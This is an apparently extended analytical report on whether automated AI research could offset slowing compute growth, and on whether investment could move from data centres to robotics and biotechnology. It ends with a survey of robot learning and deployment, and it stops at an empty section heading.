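Growth in scale can look like progress in algorithms. Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one in a small run, and its advantage doubles each time the run becomes ten times as large. In a run 1,000 times as large, the new design needs only a sixteenth as much compute as the old one. The new design brought a twofold gain at the original scale, and increasing the scale multiplied that gain by eight.

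If training runs stopped growing, that eightfold part would stop too. A gain of 100-fold over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, so algorithmic progress at a fixed scale may have been much slower than the usual estimate of threefold a year. If spending stayed constant, training runs would still grow, but gains that depend on scale would come more slowly.

Large gains are still possible in the 2030s. Training runs are already enormous, so a new design whose advantage grows with scale could save a lot of compute as soon as researchers found it. But most of the past gain came from one such invention, so it is hard to predict from a smooth trend when the next one will come.

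### Whether more researchers can replace more compute

Researchers have to train models to test most ideas. If an AI developer gained a million automated researchers but no more chips, those researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test. On this view, automated research would speed up progress briefly and then run short of compute.

The opposing view is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, stop failing runs earlier, write faster code and learn from small models before training a large one. Developers would then gain more knowledge from the same chips.

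Economists express this disagreement with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers and a developer responds by using 2% less compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity of zero means that neither input can replace the other at all. A standard formula connects it to research output:

Q = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

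Here Q is research output, L is research labour, K is compute for experiments and σ is the elasticity. The table starts with one unit each of labour and compute, then adds only labour.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

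At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research output. At 1 or above, more labour can raise output without limit, though at exactly 1 a tenfold increase in output takes 100 times as much labour.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The baseline estimate, which counts all research compute, is about 2.6, because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade and the companies bought far more of it per researcher.

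The alternative estimate assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Under this assumption, the elasticity is about −0.1, effectively zero. Data from the same four companies can therefore support either side, depending on whether small experiments are good enough.

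In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argued that smaller experiments are often useful, and that the same chips can run more experiments as algorithms become more efficient. If only experiments near the largest scale were useful, he reasoned, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest runs grew so much that developers could run fewer experiments of that size. He also doubted that other industries' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour apply to AI research, since low values imply that even an unlimited number of brilliant, very fast researchers could speed it up only a few times.

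The work of Gundlach and colleagues has evidence for both sides. A single comparison between small models would have missed most of the transformer's advantage, so relying on small tests is risky. But the team detected that advantage without training a frontier model, by comparing models of several sizes and extending the trend. Small experiments can work if researchers design them to show how a method performs as it is scaled up, although a long extrapolation can be wrong.

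Ho and Whitfill argued in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that more analysis of past data would not settle the question. The data cover only a few companies, where compute and staff grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. An experiment would vary researchers' compute and measure the effect on their progress. Only a developer with a large research staff could run this experiment at a realistic scale, and it would have to accept slower work from some of its teams.

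### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to seeing how automated research affects a developer's overall progress. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Infobae.

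The main published evidence for this estimate is the faster growth of Anthropic's benchmark index. According to Zvi, METR also examined data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI agents, and interviewed about 15 people. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

It is harder to show that AI caused the faster progress, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and that fully autonomous work still contributes less.

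In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers little weight. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report because of the survey's small sample and framing, and because it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

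Anthropic's code output is a less subjective measure but still hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. Doubling each researcher's output would also not double the company's progress if researchers were waiting for compute.

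Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers can see METR's conclusion that there is no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but not the reasons for it. METR changed its mind several times about individual bottlenecks and isn't confident in that conclusion.

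The estimated doubling could also be too high, because Anthropic's index consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI tends to do best, and because progress on the index before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

OpenAI has published more about what its agents do than about their effect on overall progress. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

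OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Reversing a 30% cut takes a 43% increase, so the researchers value the agents about as much as 43% more compute. This suggests that labour can replace some compute at the margin. However, this is only a survey, and a one-time 30% cut is very different from years of slow compute growth.

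Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Researchers had gained both better agents and more compute, so it is unclear from the record which mattered more. OpenAI expects compute could become a more important limit as agents remove other obstacles.

Agents need compute too. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI's costs are probably lower than its list prices, but chips that are running agents can't be used for experiments at the same time. If total compute grew slowly, developers would have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

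AI can also save compute directly. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer can't expect a 52-fold gain across its whole operation, because engineers have already optimised the code that uses most of its chips. But even a 20% saving in that code would be very valuable when compute is scarce.

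Choosing which experiments to run remains much harder for AI. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data, and they rarely changed course when an approach failed. They left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, so a lack of compute did not hold them back. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. Still, the argument that clever researchers can manage with fewer experiments depends on the kind of judgement these agents lacked.

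### How large a speed-up would offset constant spending

A rough calculation can show whether an effect of the size METR found would be enough. If compute and algorithms have contributed equally to progress, each improving about 3.3-fold a year, together they have raised effective compute almost 11-fold a year. If compute growth falls to 1.42-fold a year, as it would for the world's total in the fourth year of constant spending, algorithms would have to improve 7.7-fold a year to maintain that rate. On the logarithmic scale used for growth rates, that is 1.7 times as fast as before.

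This assumes that algorithms would otherwise keep improving at their old pace. If algorithmic progress is instead proportional to growth in compute for experiments, it also slows to 1.42-fold a year. Automated research would then have to make algorithmic progress 5.8 times as fast.

| Growth in a developer's compute after spending levels off | Speed-up needed if algorithms keep their old pace | Speed-up needed if algorithms slow along with compute |
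|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold a year (the developer takes a rising share of the world's compute) | 1.3× | 2.0× |
| 1.78-fold (world total, first year) | 1.5× | 3.1× |
| 1.42-fold (world total, fourth year) | 1.7× | 5.8× |

Gundlach and colleagues' findings point towards the higher requirements. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year without growth in scale, they would need to improve about five times as fast to reach 7.7-fold a year.

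METR's twofold figure covers all of Anthropic's progress, so it has to be converted to a figure for algorithms before it can be compared with the table. If compute supplied half of the earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, algorithms must have improved three times as fast as before for the total to double. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone would have made algorithms improve about 2.6 times as fast. The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for total progress into 1.5 to 4.2 for AI's effect on algorithms.

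A speed-up of 2.6 times would make up for flat spending if algorithms otherwise kept improving at their old pace. If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute growth, the speed-up would fall well short in the fourth year, although a developer that kept taking a larger share of the world's chips could still maintain its pace. But Anthropic achieved its speed-up while its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. Some of the gain could disappear without that growth, even if the growth hadn't accelerated.

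A single speed-up also fades as researchers use up the easier ideas, so the amount of research has to keep growing. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, improving algorithms 7.7-fold a year requires research input to grow at about the same rate. If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 1, and labour has two-thirds of the weight, labour would have to grow about 18-fold a year while compute grew 1.42-fold. If prices kept falling at the rate Roodman and Bye measured, a constant budget for AI agents would buy 13 times as much work of a given quality each year. That is somewhat less than the 18-fold growth needed, though the agents would also improve. With an elasticity above 1, labour growth of about eightfold a year would eventually be enough. With an elasticity below 1, no amount of extra labour would keep up the pace for long.

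Automated research could make up for much of a slowdown in compute growth without causing the runaway self-improvement that some researchers expect. Offsetting constant spending is easier because compute would still be growing. For self-improvement to run away, each improvement in AI would have to produce at least as large an improvement in the next round, without help from other sources. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the present feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

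## How money could move from data centres to other uses

Even if AI keeps improving after data-centre spending levels off, robotics and biotechnology won't automatically receive more money. If the hyperscalers spent $1.2 trillion in both 2027 and 2028, their spending would have stopped growing, but data centres would still take up $1.2 trillion a year.

A cut in spending might not free any cash either, because the companies now borrow part of what they spend. In the earlier example based on Goldman Sachs' growth rates, they have to raise $248 billion from outside one year after the cash-flow crossover. If they cut capex by 10%, they would borrow about half as much and still have nothing left over. The investors who would have bought their bonds would need to invest that money elsewhere, but funds that hold highly rated bonds mostly buy other highly rated bonds, not shares in robot start-ups.

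Capital becomes available for other uses only if data-centre spending falls far enough, AI raises profits, or investors start to prefer something else. Rising profits could release a lot of capital. If capex in the example stayed at $1,232 billion while operating cash flow kept growing by 23% a year, the shortfall would almost disappear the next year and become a surplus of about $260 billion the year after. But much of this cash-flow growth would have to come from AI customers, so companies that had stopped expanding because of weak demand probably wouldn't get it.

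### Company budgets

Some of the companies that build data centres already invest in robotics and biotechnology. Alphabet owns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. *Market snapshot* (jahangeerm, 2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026. In May, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $2.1 billion round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, with money from Alphabet, two of its investment funds and several state-backed investors. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) reports that one of those funds, CapitalG, had also led a $600 million round for Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models that control robots.

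Even if Alphabet had provided all the money that Waymo and Isomorphic raised, the sums would have been small compared with its capital spending. At the third-quarter rate, Waymo's $16 billion equals about four weeks of that spending and Isomorphic's $2.1 billion about four days. Both companies raised the money while Alphabet was sharply increasing its data-centre budget, so their funding did not depend on that budget levelling off.

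Amazon's total capex covers its retail and delivery business as well as its data centres, so a shift in spending from one to the other might not show up in the total. If Amazon spent less on servers and more on warehouse robots, its capex could stay the same.

Nvidia sells computers for robots but earns most of its money from data centres. A fall in data-centre spending would give it a stronger reason to develop the robot market but less profit to invest in it. Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot, still earns most of its revenue from cars, so its robot budget depends much less on data-centre spending.

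McKinsey Global Institute's *The race takes off in the next big arenas of competition* identifies nine large companies that can use their profits to enter one new industry after another. In 2025 they generated more than $700 billion of operating cash flow and invested more than $800 billion in research and capex. The difference is not a shortfall, because companies deduct most research costs before they report operating cash flow. These companies can fund a new field without cutting their data-centre budgets.

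### Investors and suppliers

If the largest AI developers stopped raising money, their backers would have a lot to invest elsewhere. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) finds that deals above $1 billion made up about half of all venture capital investment in AI. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised $172 billion, according to jahangeerm's figures. That is about six times what robotics start-ups raised in all of 2025. But investors who wanted a stake in OpenAI might not want one in a robot maker.

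Successful AI investments could also free up money for other uses. Anthropic's early backers own shares that they can eventually sell on the stock market, and venture funds return such gains to their own investors, who may put them into newer companies. Robotics investments have returned very little so far. Javaheri counts $27.7 billion of venture investment in robotics in 2025, but only $157 million from sales and stock-market listings of robotics companies.

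People who buy existing shares in a robot maker pay the previous shareholders, not the company. A higher share price helps the company only if it sells new shares or uses its shares to pay staff or buy other businesses. Many predictions that investors will "rotate" from one industry to another are therefore of little use for predicting where companies will build.

Stock-market investors had not moved towards robotics or biotechnology by the end of 2025. McKinsey calculates that companies in semiconductors, cloud services and AI software gained almost $10.8 trillion of market value over three years. Robotics, shared driverless vehicles, new kinds of aircraft and modular construction together gained about $165 billion, and non-medical biotechnology gained about $16 billion.

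If data-centre orders fell, suppliers would look for new customers. Some depend heavily on a few buyers. Microsoft and Meta, for example, accounted for about 42% of sales at Arista Networks, which makes networking equipment, in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Barron's. Memory makers could sell more to manufacturers of phones, cars and robots, and turbine makers could serve the utilities that data centres have outbid, but Arista's data-centre switches have no obvious use in robots. Robot makers and laboratories are also much smaller customers, so suppliers could not quickly replace hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre orders by selling to them.

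### What can be reused

Chips are the easiest part of a data centre to put to another use. The processors that train language models can also train models that control robots or predict how a drug binds to a protein. If demand from chatbots and coding agents fell, robotics and drug companies could rent compute cheaply, even if investors put no new money into their fields. But server chips draw too much power to work inside a mobile robot, and they can't replace motors, factories, laboratories or clinical trials.

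A grid connection or gas turbine can supply a factory instead of a data centre, but the grid connection is useful only to someone who wants to build in the same place. The buildings are harder to convert because their cooling and electrical systems are designed for dense racks of servers.

Engineers who train language models could move to robot models fairly easily, and electricians who wire data centres could wire factories. Neither group can replace the mechanical engineers who design robot hands or the biologists who run experiments. Moving staff and equipment would therefore help most with software for robotics and drug discovery, and least with the physical work.

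### How the sums compare

The latest full-year figures are for 2025. Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time* puts the five hyperscalers' capital spending at $448 billion. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion for four companies, and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $416 billion for the same four, including some leased equipment.

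Estimates for robotics vary even more. The PitchBook total that Javaheri reports includes drones, surgical robots and farm machines. TechRound cites almost $14 billion from Crunchbase, while AI Info Trend's *How AI Took Over 2025 VC* cites $40.7 billion from CB Insights. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts private investment in AI companies only.

Fierce Biotech's *AI may be the key to reigniting VC interest in biotech* reports PitchBook's funding total for drug development over 12 months ending in 2025, while New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI in drug discovery market?* covers the calendar year. Stanford HAI's pharmaceutical category is broader than drug discovery.

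| Field and source of the estimate | Investment in 2025 | Share of $448 billion capex that would double it |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics, CB Insights | $40.7 billion | 9.1% |
| Robotics, PitchBook | $27.7 billion | 6.2% |
| Robotics, Crunchbase | almost $14 billion | about 3% |
| AI companies in robotics, Stanford HAI | $7.8 billion | 1.8% |
| AI companies in pharmaceuticals, Stanford HAI | $10.6 billion | 2.4% |
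| AI drug development, PitchBook | $3.2 billion | 0.7% |
| AI drug discovery, New Market Pitch | $2.7 billion | 0.6% |

On PitchBook's figures, doubling investment in robotics and biotechnology would take about 7% of one year's data-centre capex. Capex has risen so much since then that the same sum is about 4% of the 2026 total. These figures leave out what large companies spend on their own robots and drug research, so they understate total investment in both fields. The percentages also compare equipment purchases with money that start-ups may spend over several years, much of it on salaries.

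Data-centre spending is so much larger than investment in robotics or biotechnology that a small shift could transform either field, but neither could replace data centres as a destination for capital. Venture capital investment worldwide totalled just over $512 billion in 2025, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025*, only slightly more than five companies' capital expenditure.

### Whether the fields could absorb more

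Venture investment in robotics about doubled, from $13.7 billion in 2024 to $27.7 billion in 2025. The number of deals rose by only 19%, so the average deal grew from about $16 million to $27 million. Part of this growth reflects higher prices for stakes in the same companies. For example, Physical Intelligence's $600 million round valued the company at twice its previous level, before counting the new money.

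The investment was also concentrated in certain kinds of robots. Military and security drones took $6.2 billion, more than a fifth of the total, while investment in warehouse and logistics robots fell by 28.5%. Robotics start-ups could probably absorb another doubling of investment. But they would have to take in about ten times as much a year as in 2025 to absorb the entire $260 billion surplus in the earlier example, and that is probably far more than they could spend well within a few years.

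Biotechnology had trouble attracting money even during the AI boom. S&P Global (2026) found that venture investment in American biotechnology fell by 8% in 2025 to $13.3 billion, the lowest since at least 2021. PitchBook's *2026 Healthcare Outlook* attributes the weak funding to poor returns on money investors misallocated during the pandemic. According to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding to experience 'continued, albeit disciplined' recovery in 2026*, investors prefer drugs that have already shown some promise over technology platforms, which many AI companies offer.

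Even so, AI drug companies raised money at a median valuation of $78 million in 2024, compared with $40 million for biopharma as a whole. Isomorphic's round alone equalled about two-thirds of PitchBook's 12-month total, so if investment doubled, one company could account for most of the increase. New Market Pitch found that, excluding that round, investment fell from $1.04 billion in early 2025 to $308 million in early 2026, although the number of deals doubled. More money can pay for more drug candidates, but each still needs years of trials.

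### Who predicts a shift

In June 2026 Goldman Sachs bankers argued that the next wave of AI investment would reach the "physical economy" of factories, mines, utilities and oil rigs, according to Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy*. They reasoned that software makes up less than 0.5% of world output, so AI could still expand into the rest. Mark Sorrell, who leads Goldman's work with industrial companies, said many manufacturers expect production lines to have far more robots than human workers within a decade.

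The size of the rest of the economy shows how much room AI has to spread, but not how much companies will invest or how soon. Goldman does not expect this wave to take money from data centres. It estimates that the world will invest $7.6 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2026 to 2031. That averages almost $1.3 trillion a year, which is more than the amount for 2026.

Goldman Sachs has a financial interest in the prediction. Its report *Harnessing AI for the Real Economy*, the basis for the Axios article, comes from its investment bank, which earns fees when companies raise money or buy one another. Technology mergers had already reached $566 billion in 2026, up from $334 billion in all of 2025. In late 2025, Goldman's research division instead expected investors to turn next to AI platform companies and businesses that use AI to become more productive.

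The anonymous investor and blogger 1963macro makes the claim most literally. *The AI Personification Trade* predicts that the next stage of the AI boom will be robots instead of data centres. It argues that power shortages and public opposition will limit data centres, that America needs robots to rebuild its manufacturing, and that a fall in share prices will make investors reconsider where to put their limited capital. The limits on data centres are real, but it is doubtful that a fall in share prices would move money into robotics, because investors who have just lost money on AI may avoid robot makers too.

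### Rival destinations

Morgan Stanley expects the boom to broaden towards software in 2028, with shortages of power and labour keeping infrastructure spending high, according to ANI. In July 2026, the bank's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* (2026) was still advising investors on opportunities in data-centre suppliers. Like Goldman, Morgan Stanley earns money when clients trade or raise capital in any industry.

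E*TRADE's *Tech outlook* cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that generative AI will bring in $1.1 trillion of revenue in 2028, including $400 billion from business software. Software competes strongly for AI revenue because customers can start paying for a new feature within months. But software companies need few factories or machines of their own. If they prosper, they may spend some of the revenue on renting compute, which would support data centres, and return much of the rest to shareholders.

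Investors were slow to accept the case for software. An index of American software shares had lost about a quarter of its value by the end of February 2026 on fears that AI would replace office programs, according to *Morgan Stanley nennt fünf Software-Aktien für 2027*. Morgan Stanley analyst Chris Quintero argues that software built for one industry is much safer. One early customer of Manhattan Associates, which makes warehouse software, pays about $150,000 a year for AI agents and saves 20% of its labour costs. This shows why a customer might buy, but it is a single case chosen to support a share recommendation.

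Investors could also move money into companies that use AI. The Straits Times' *Companies using AI to boost margins will lead next market rally* reports Morgan Stanley's finding that 44% of large American companies cite at least one measurable benefit from AI, up from 32%. The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* criticised an earlier version of this count because it relied on what companies told investors, not on published measurements. iProfesional's *Morgan Stanley mira más allá de Nvidia* adds energy, telecommunications, cybersecurity and industrial automation as alternatives. Only industrial automation overlaps much with robotics, and the list does not include biotechnology.

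### What happened after earlier booms

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was much larger relative to the economy than AI investment is now. Railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845, and investment peaked at about 7% of national output, according to Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync*. When investors realised that profits would disappoint, investment fell so steeply that the economy went into recession, as the economist Paul Krugman recounts. Total investment shrank, so not all the money that had been going into railways moved to other industries.

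American telecommunications followed a similar path. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a private research note, reports that annual investment in communications equipment rose from $62 billion in 1996 to over $135 billion in 2000, after inflation. Companies had planned for internet traffic to double every hundred days, which would have multiplied it about 2,000-fold in three years. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, or growing eightfold in three years.

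By the early 2000s companies had laid more than 80 million miles of optical fibre in the United States, and most of it sat unused for years. The price of long-distance capacity fell by around 90% on some measures, and heavily indebted carriers such as WorldCom went bankrupt. New uses appeared slowly. Netflix, for example, began streaming films in 2007, seven years after the boom's peak. In other technology booms, according to EconoFact, investment also collapsed to more normal levels and new products took longer than people expected.

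The companies that led the telecoms boom mostly did badly for shareholders. Cisco, which made networking equipment, lost about 89% of its market value and did not regain its 2000 share price until December 2025. Of the ten largest American companies in 2000, only Microsoft clearly beat the stock market over the next 25 years. Later businesses that used the cheap network capacity benefited most, along with their customers.

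John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, uses the term "useful bubble" for an episode in which investors lose money but their enthusiasm quickly produces infrastructure that society keeps. A related argument is that bubbles pay for risky ideas that cautious investors would reject. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI follows that pattern, robot makers and drug developers could gain a lot from cheap AI without receiving any of the capital that now goes into data centres.

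But companies can also build the wrong things during a bubble. Turner's co-author William Quinn told Harford that the railway boom left Britain with an inefficient network that still causes problems. Odlyzko says investors who held on to their shares after the boom of the 1830s eventually did well, unlike many in the 1840s and 1860s. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that reliable figures available in the 1840s already pointed to too little demand for the planned lines.

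A collapse like the one in telecoms is less likely in AI, because the hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses and AI revenue is already growing fast. If one did happen, less would remain for later users, because AI chips last only a few years, whereas fibre laid in 2000 was still valuable when streaming arrived. Robotics and drug companies would have to use the cheap compute within those few years.

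## Robotics as the next large use of AI

Cheap computing power would help robotics companies because more of them now train robots instead of programming every movement. A conventional factory robot repeats movements an engineer set in advance, so parts have to arrive in the same place each time. A robot that adjusts to what its cameras show could also work in warehouses, shops and homes, but few yet work there reliably enough to justify their cost.

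### How a robot learns to move

Many new robot controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs). *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) lists their inputs as one or more camera images, an instruction in words, and the positions of the robot's joints and gripper. The model uses these to predict a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some or all of them, then takes new images so the model can predict the next sequence. The motors receive new commands many times a second, so the robot can react when a towel slips or someone moves a box.

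Developers train these models mainly on demonstrations, which record the camera images and the arm's movements at each moment. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded movements. The robot can then practise through reinforcement learning, which Physical Intelligence (2026) uses to make its models faster and more reliable.

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on many tasks so that developers can adapt it to a new job with little extra data. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, combines a 4-billion-parameter Google language model with an 860-million-parameter component that generates movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The language model helps with planning. It has learned from text and pictures what a mug looks like, and that someone clearing a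 table should remove the dishes before wiping it.

Text and pictures contain little information about touch, such as how hard to grip a wet glass or how a key feels when it catches in a lock. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, it took her four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people have never recorded and stored touch as they have sound and images.

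### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot training data reported at the time amounted to about one year.

Companies can collect more data by having people steer robots remotely, but each hour of data takes an hour of a person's and a robot's time. Simulation is much cheaper and works well for walking and flying. It is unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't accurately recover three-dimensional finger movements from flat images.

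Goldberg prefers to use robots in narrow jobs that bring in revenue and to collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. But data from sorting packages is of little use for training a robot to cook, so companies would have to expand from one job to similar ones.

Generalist, a robotics company, instead records people wearing sensors as they work. It had 270,000 hours of recordings (31 years) in November 2025 and more than 500,000 hours (57 years) by April 2026. If the total doubled every six months, it would reach 100,000 years in a little over five years. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported in November, collecting that much would take about 1,700 years. But nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models, and recordings of people don't include the commands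 that a robot's motors need.

More data does improve robot models in a fairly predictable way. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the error in predicting the next movement follows a power law:

L = (D_c ÷ D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, ten times the data would reduce the error by 21%. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. More data also raised success rates on real robots. Generalist found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its volume, so counting hours of data can overstate progress.

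Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that the company's next model, also called GEN-1, had a 99% success rate on three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64% on these tasks, and a model without the large initial training averaged 19%. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task, and folded a box in 12 seconds instead of 34. Generalist, which sells the model, ran these tests itself and acknowledges that some other tasks didn't reach 99%.

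### Performance in unfamiliar settings

Success rates depend heavily on how closely a test resembles the training. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the model in *NF-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 1,967 of 2,000 attempts, or 98%. *WLA³* (2026) tested six tasks on a real robot, with objects in new positions, different lighting and different backgrounds. Its model succeeded 81.9% of the time and Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 succeeded 66.2%, even though both had trained on demonstrations of the same six tasks.

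Robot models handle changes in lighting and background relatively easily. They usually do worse when someone moves the camera or changes the starting position of the robot or objects, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026).

Models do far worse on tasks they haven't practised. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five models, including π0.5, on tasks that require common sense, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when something hid or covered the object. No model passed the test of tracking an object that had gone out of sight, because the models couldn't properly use earlier images.

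Some models struggle even in familiar conditions. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), an older design called ACT, which has no language model, succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts at real tasks such as folding a towel, and in 3 of 40 attempts in unfamiliar conditions. GEN-1's 99% is therefore good evidence of performance on repeated jobs at a fixed workstation, but weak evidence of how a robot would manage in an unfamiliar kitchen.

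### What robots do now

Most working robots are still conventional machines. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and now have 5 million in use, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). China installed 59% of the new robots. The IFR expects yearly installations to grow about 7% a year from 2026, reaching 806,000 in 2029. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. That is about 2% of the hyperscalers' expected capital spending for 2026.

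Sales of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, rose 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Nearly half of the robots sold move goods.

Humanoid robots attract more attention but sell in much smaller numbers. Companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at 19,100, while Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) puts them at nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry body counts more than 40,000 from China alone, as Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

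Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, a Chinese company that mostly makes legged robots, objects to its rival AgiBot counting wheeled robots as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

Shipments are also a poor measure of useful work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) finds that more than 60% of the 22,000 humanoids it counted went to entertainment, data collection and research. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total, which is fewer than the number of industrial robots that factories install in three days.

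WAM reports a different estimate, with industrial and commercial uses taking more than 70% of shipments. The two estimates could be compatible if "commercial" includes robots hired for shows or to guide visitors. IDC's (2026) finding is closer to Counterpoint's, with over 85% of humanoids used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

Some robots with learned controllers do paid work, usually with human help. A partner of Physical Intelligence uses robots to fold laundry for customers in laundromats and homes, and remote specialists step in when a robot has trouble. AgiBot's wheeled G2 works on electronics and car-parts production lines. In Beijing, a cleaning robot that folds clothes and changes rubbish bags arrives with a human cleaner, according to Chan (2026) in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*.

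Driverless taxis are the most mature case of AI controlling a machine in public. Waymo carries passengers in several American cities, and remote operators guide its cars through unfamiliar situations. Driving avoids the hardest problem in robotics, because a car has to stay clear of objects instead of handling them. Goldberg notes that Waymo also combines learned models with conventional engineering, and its cars collect more data as they work.

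### Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker

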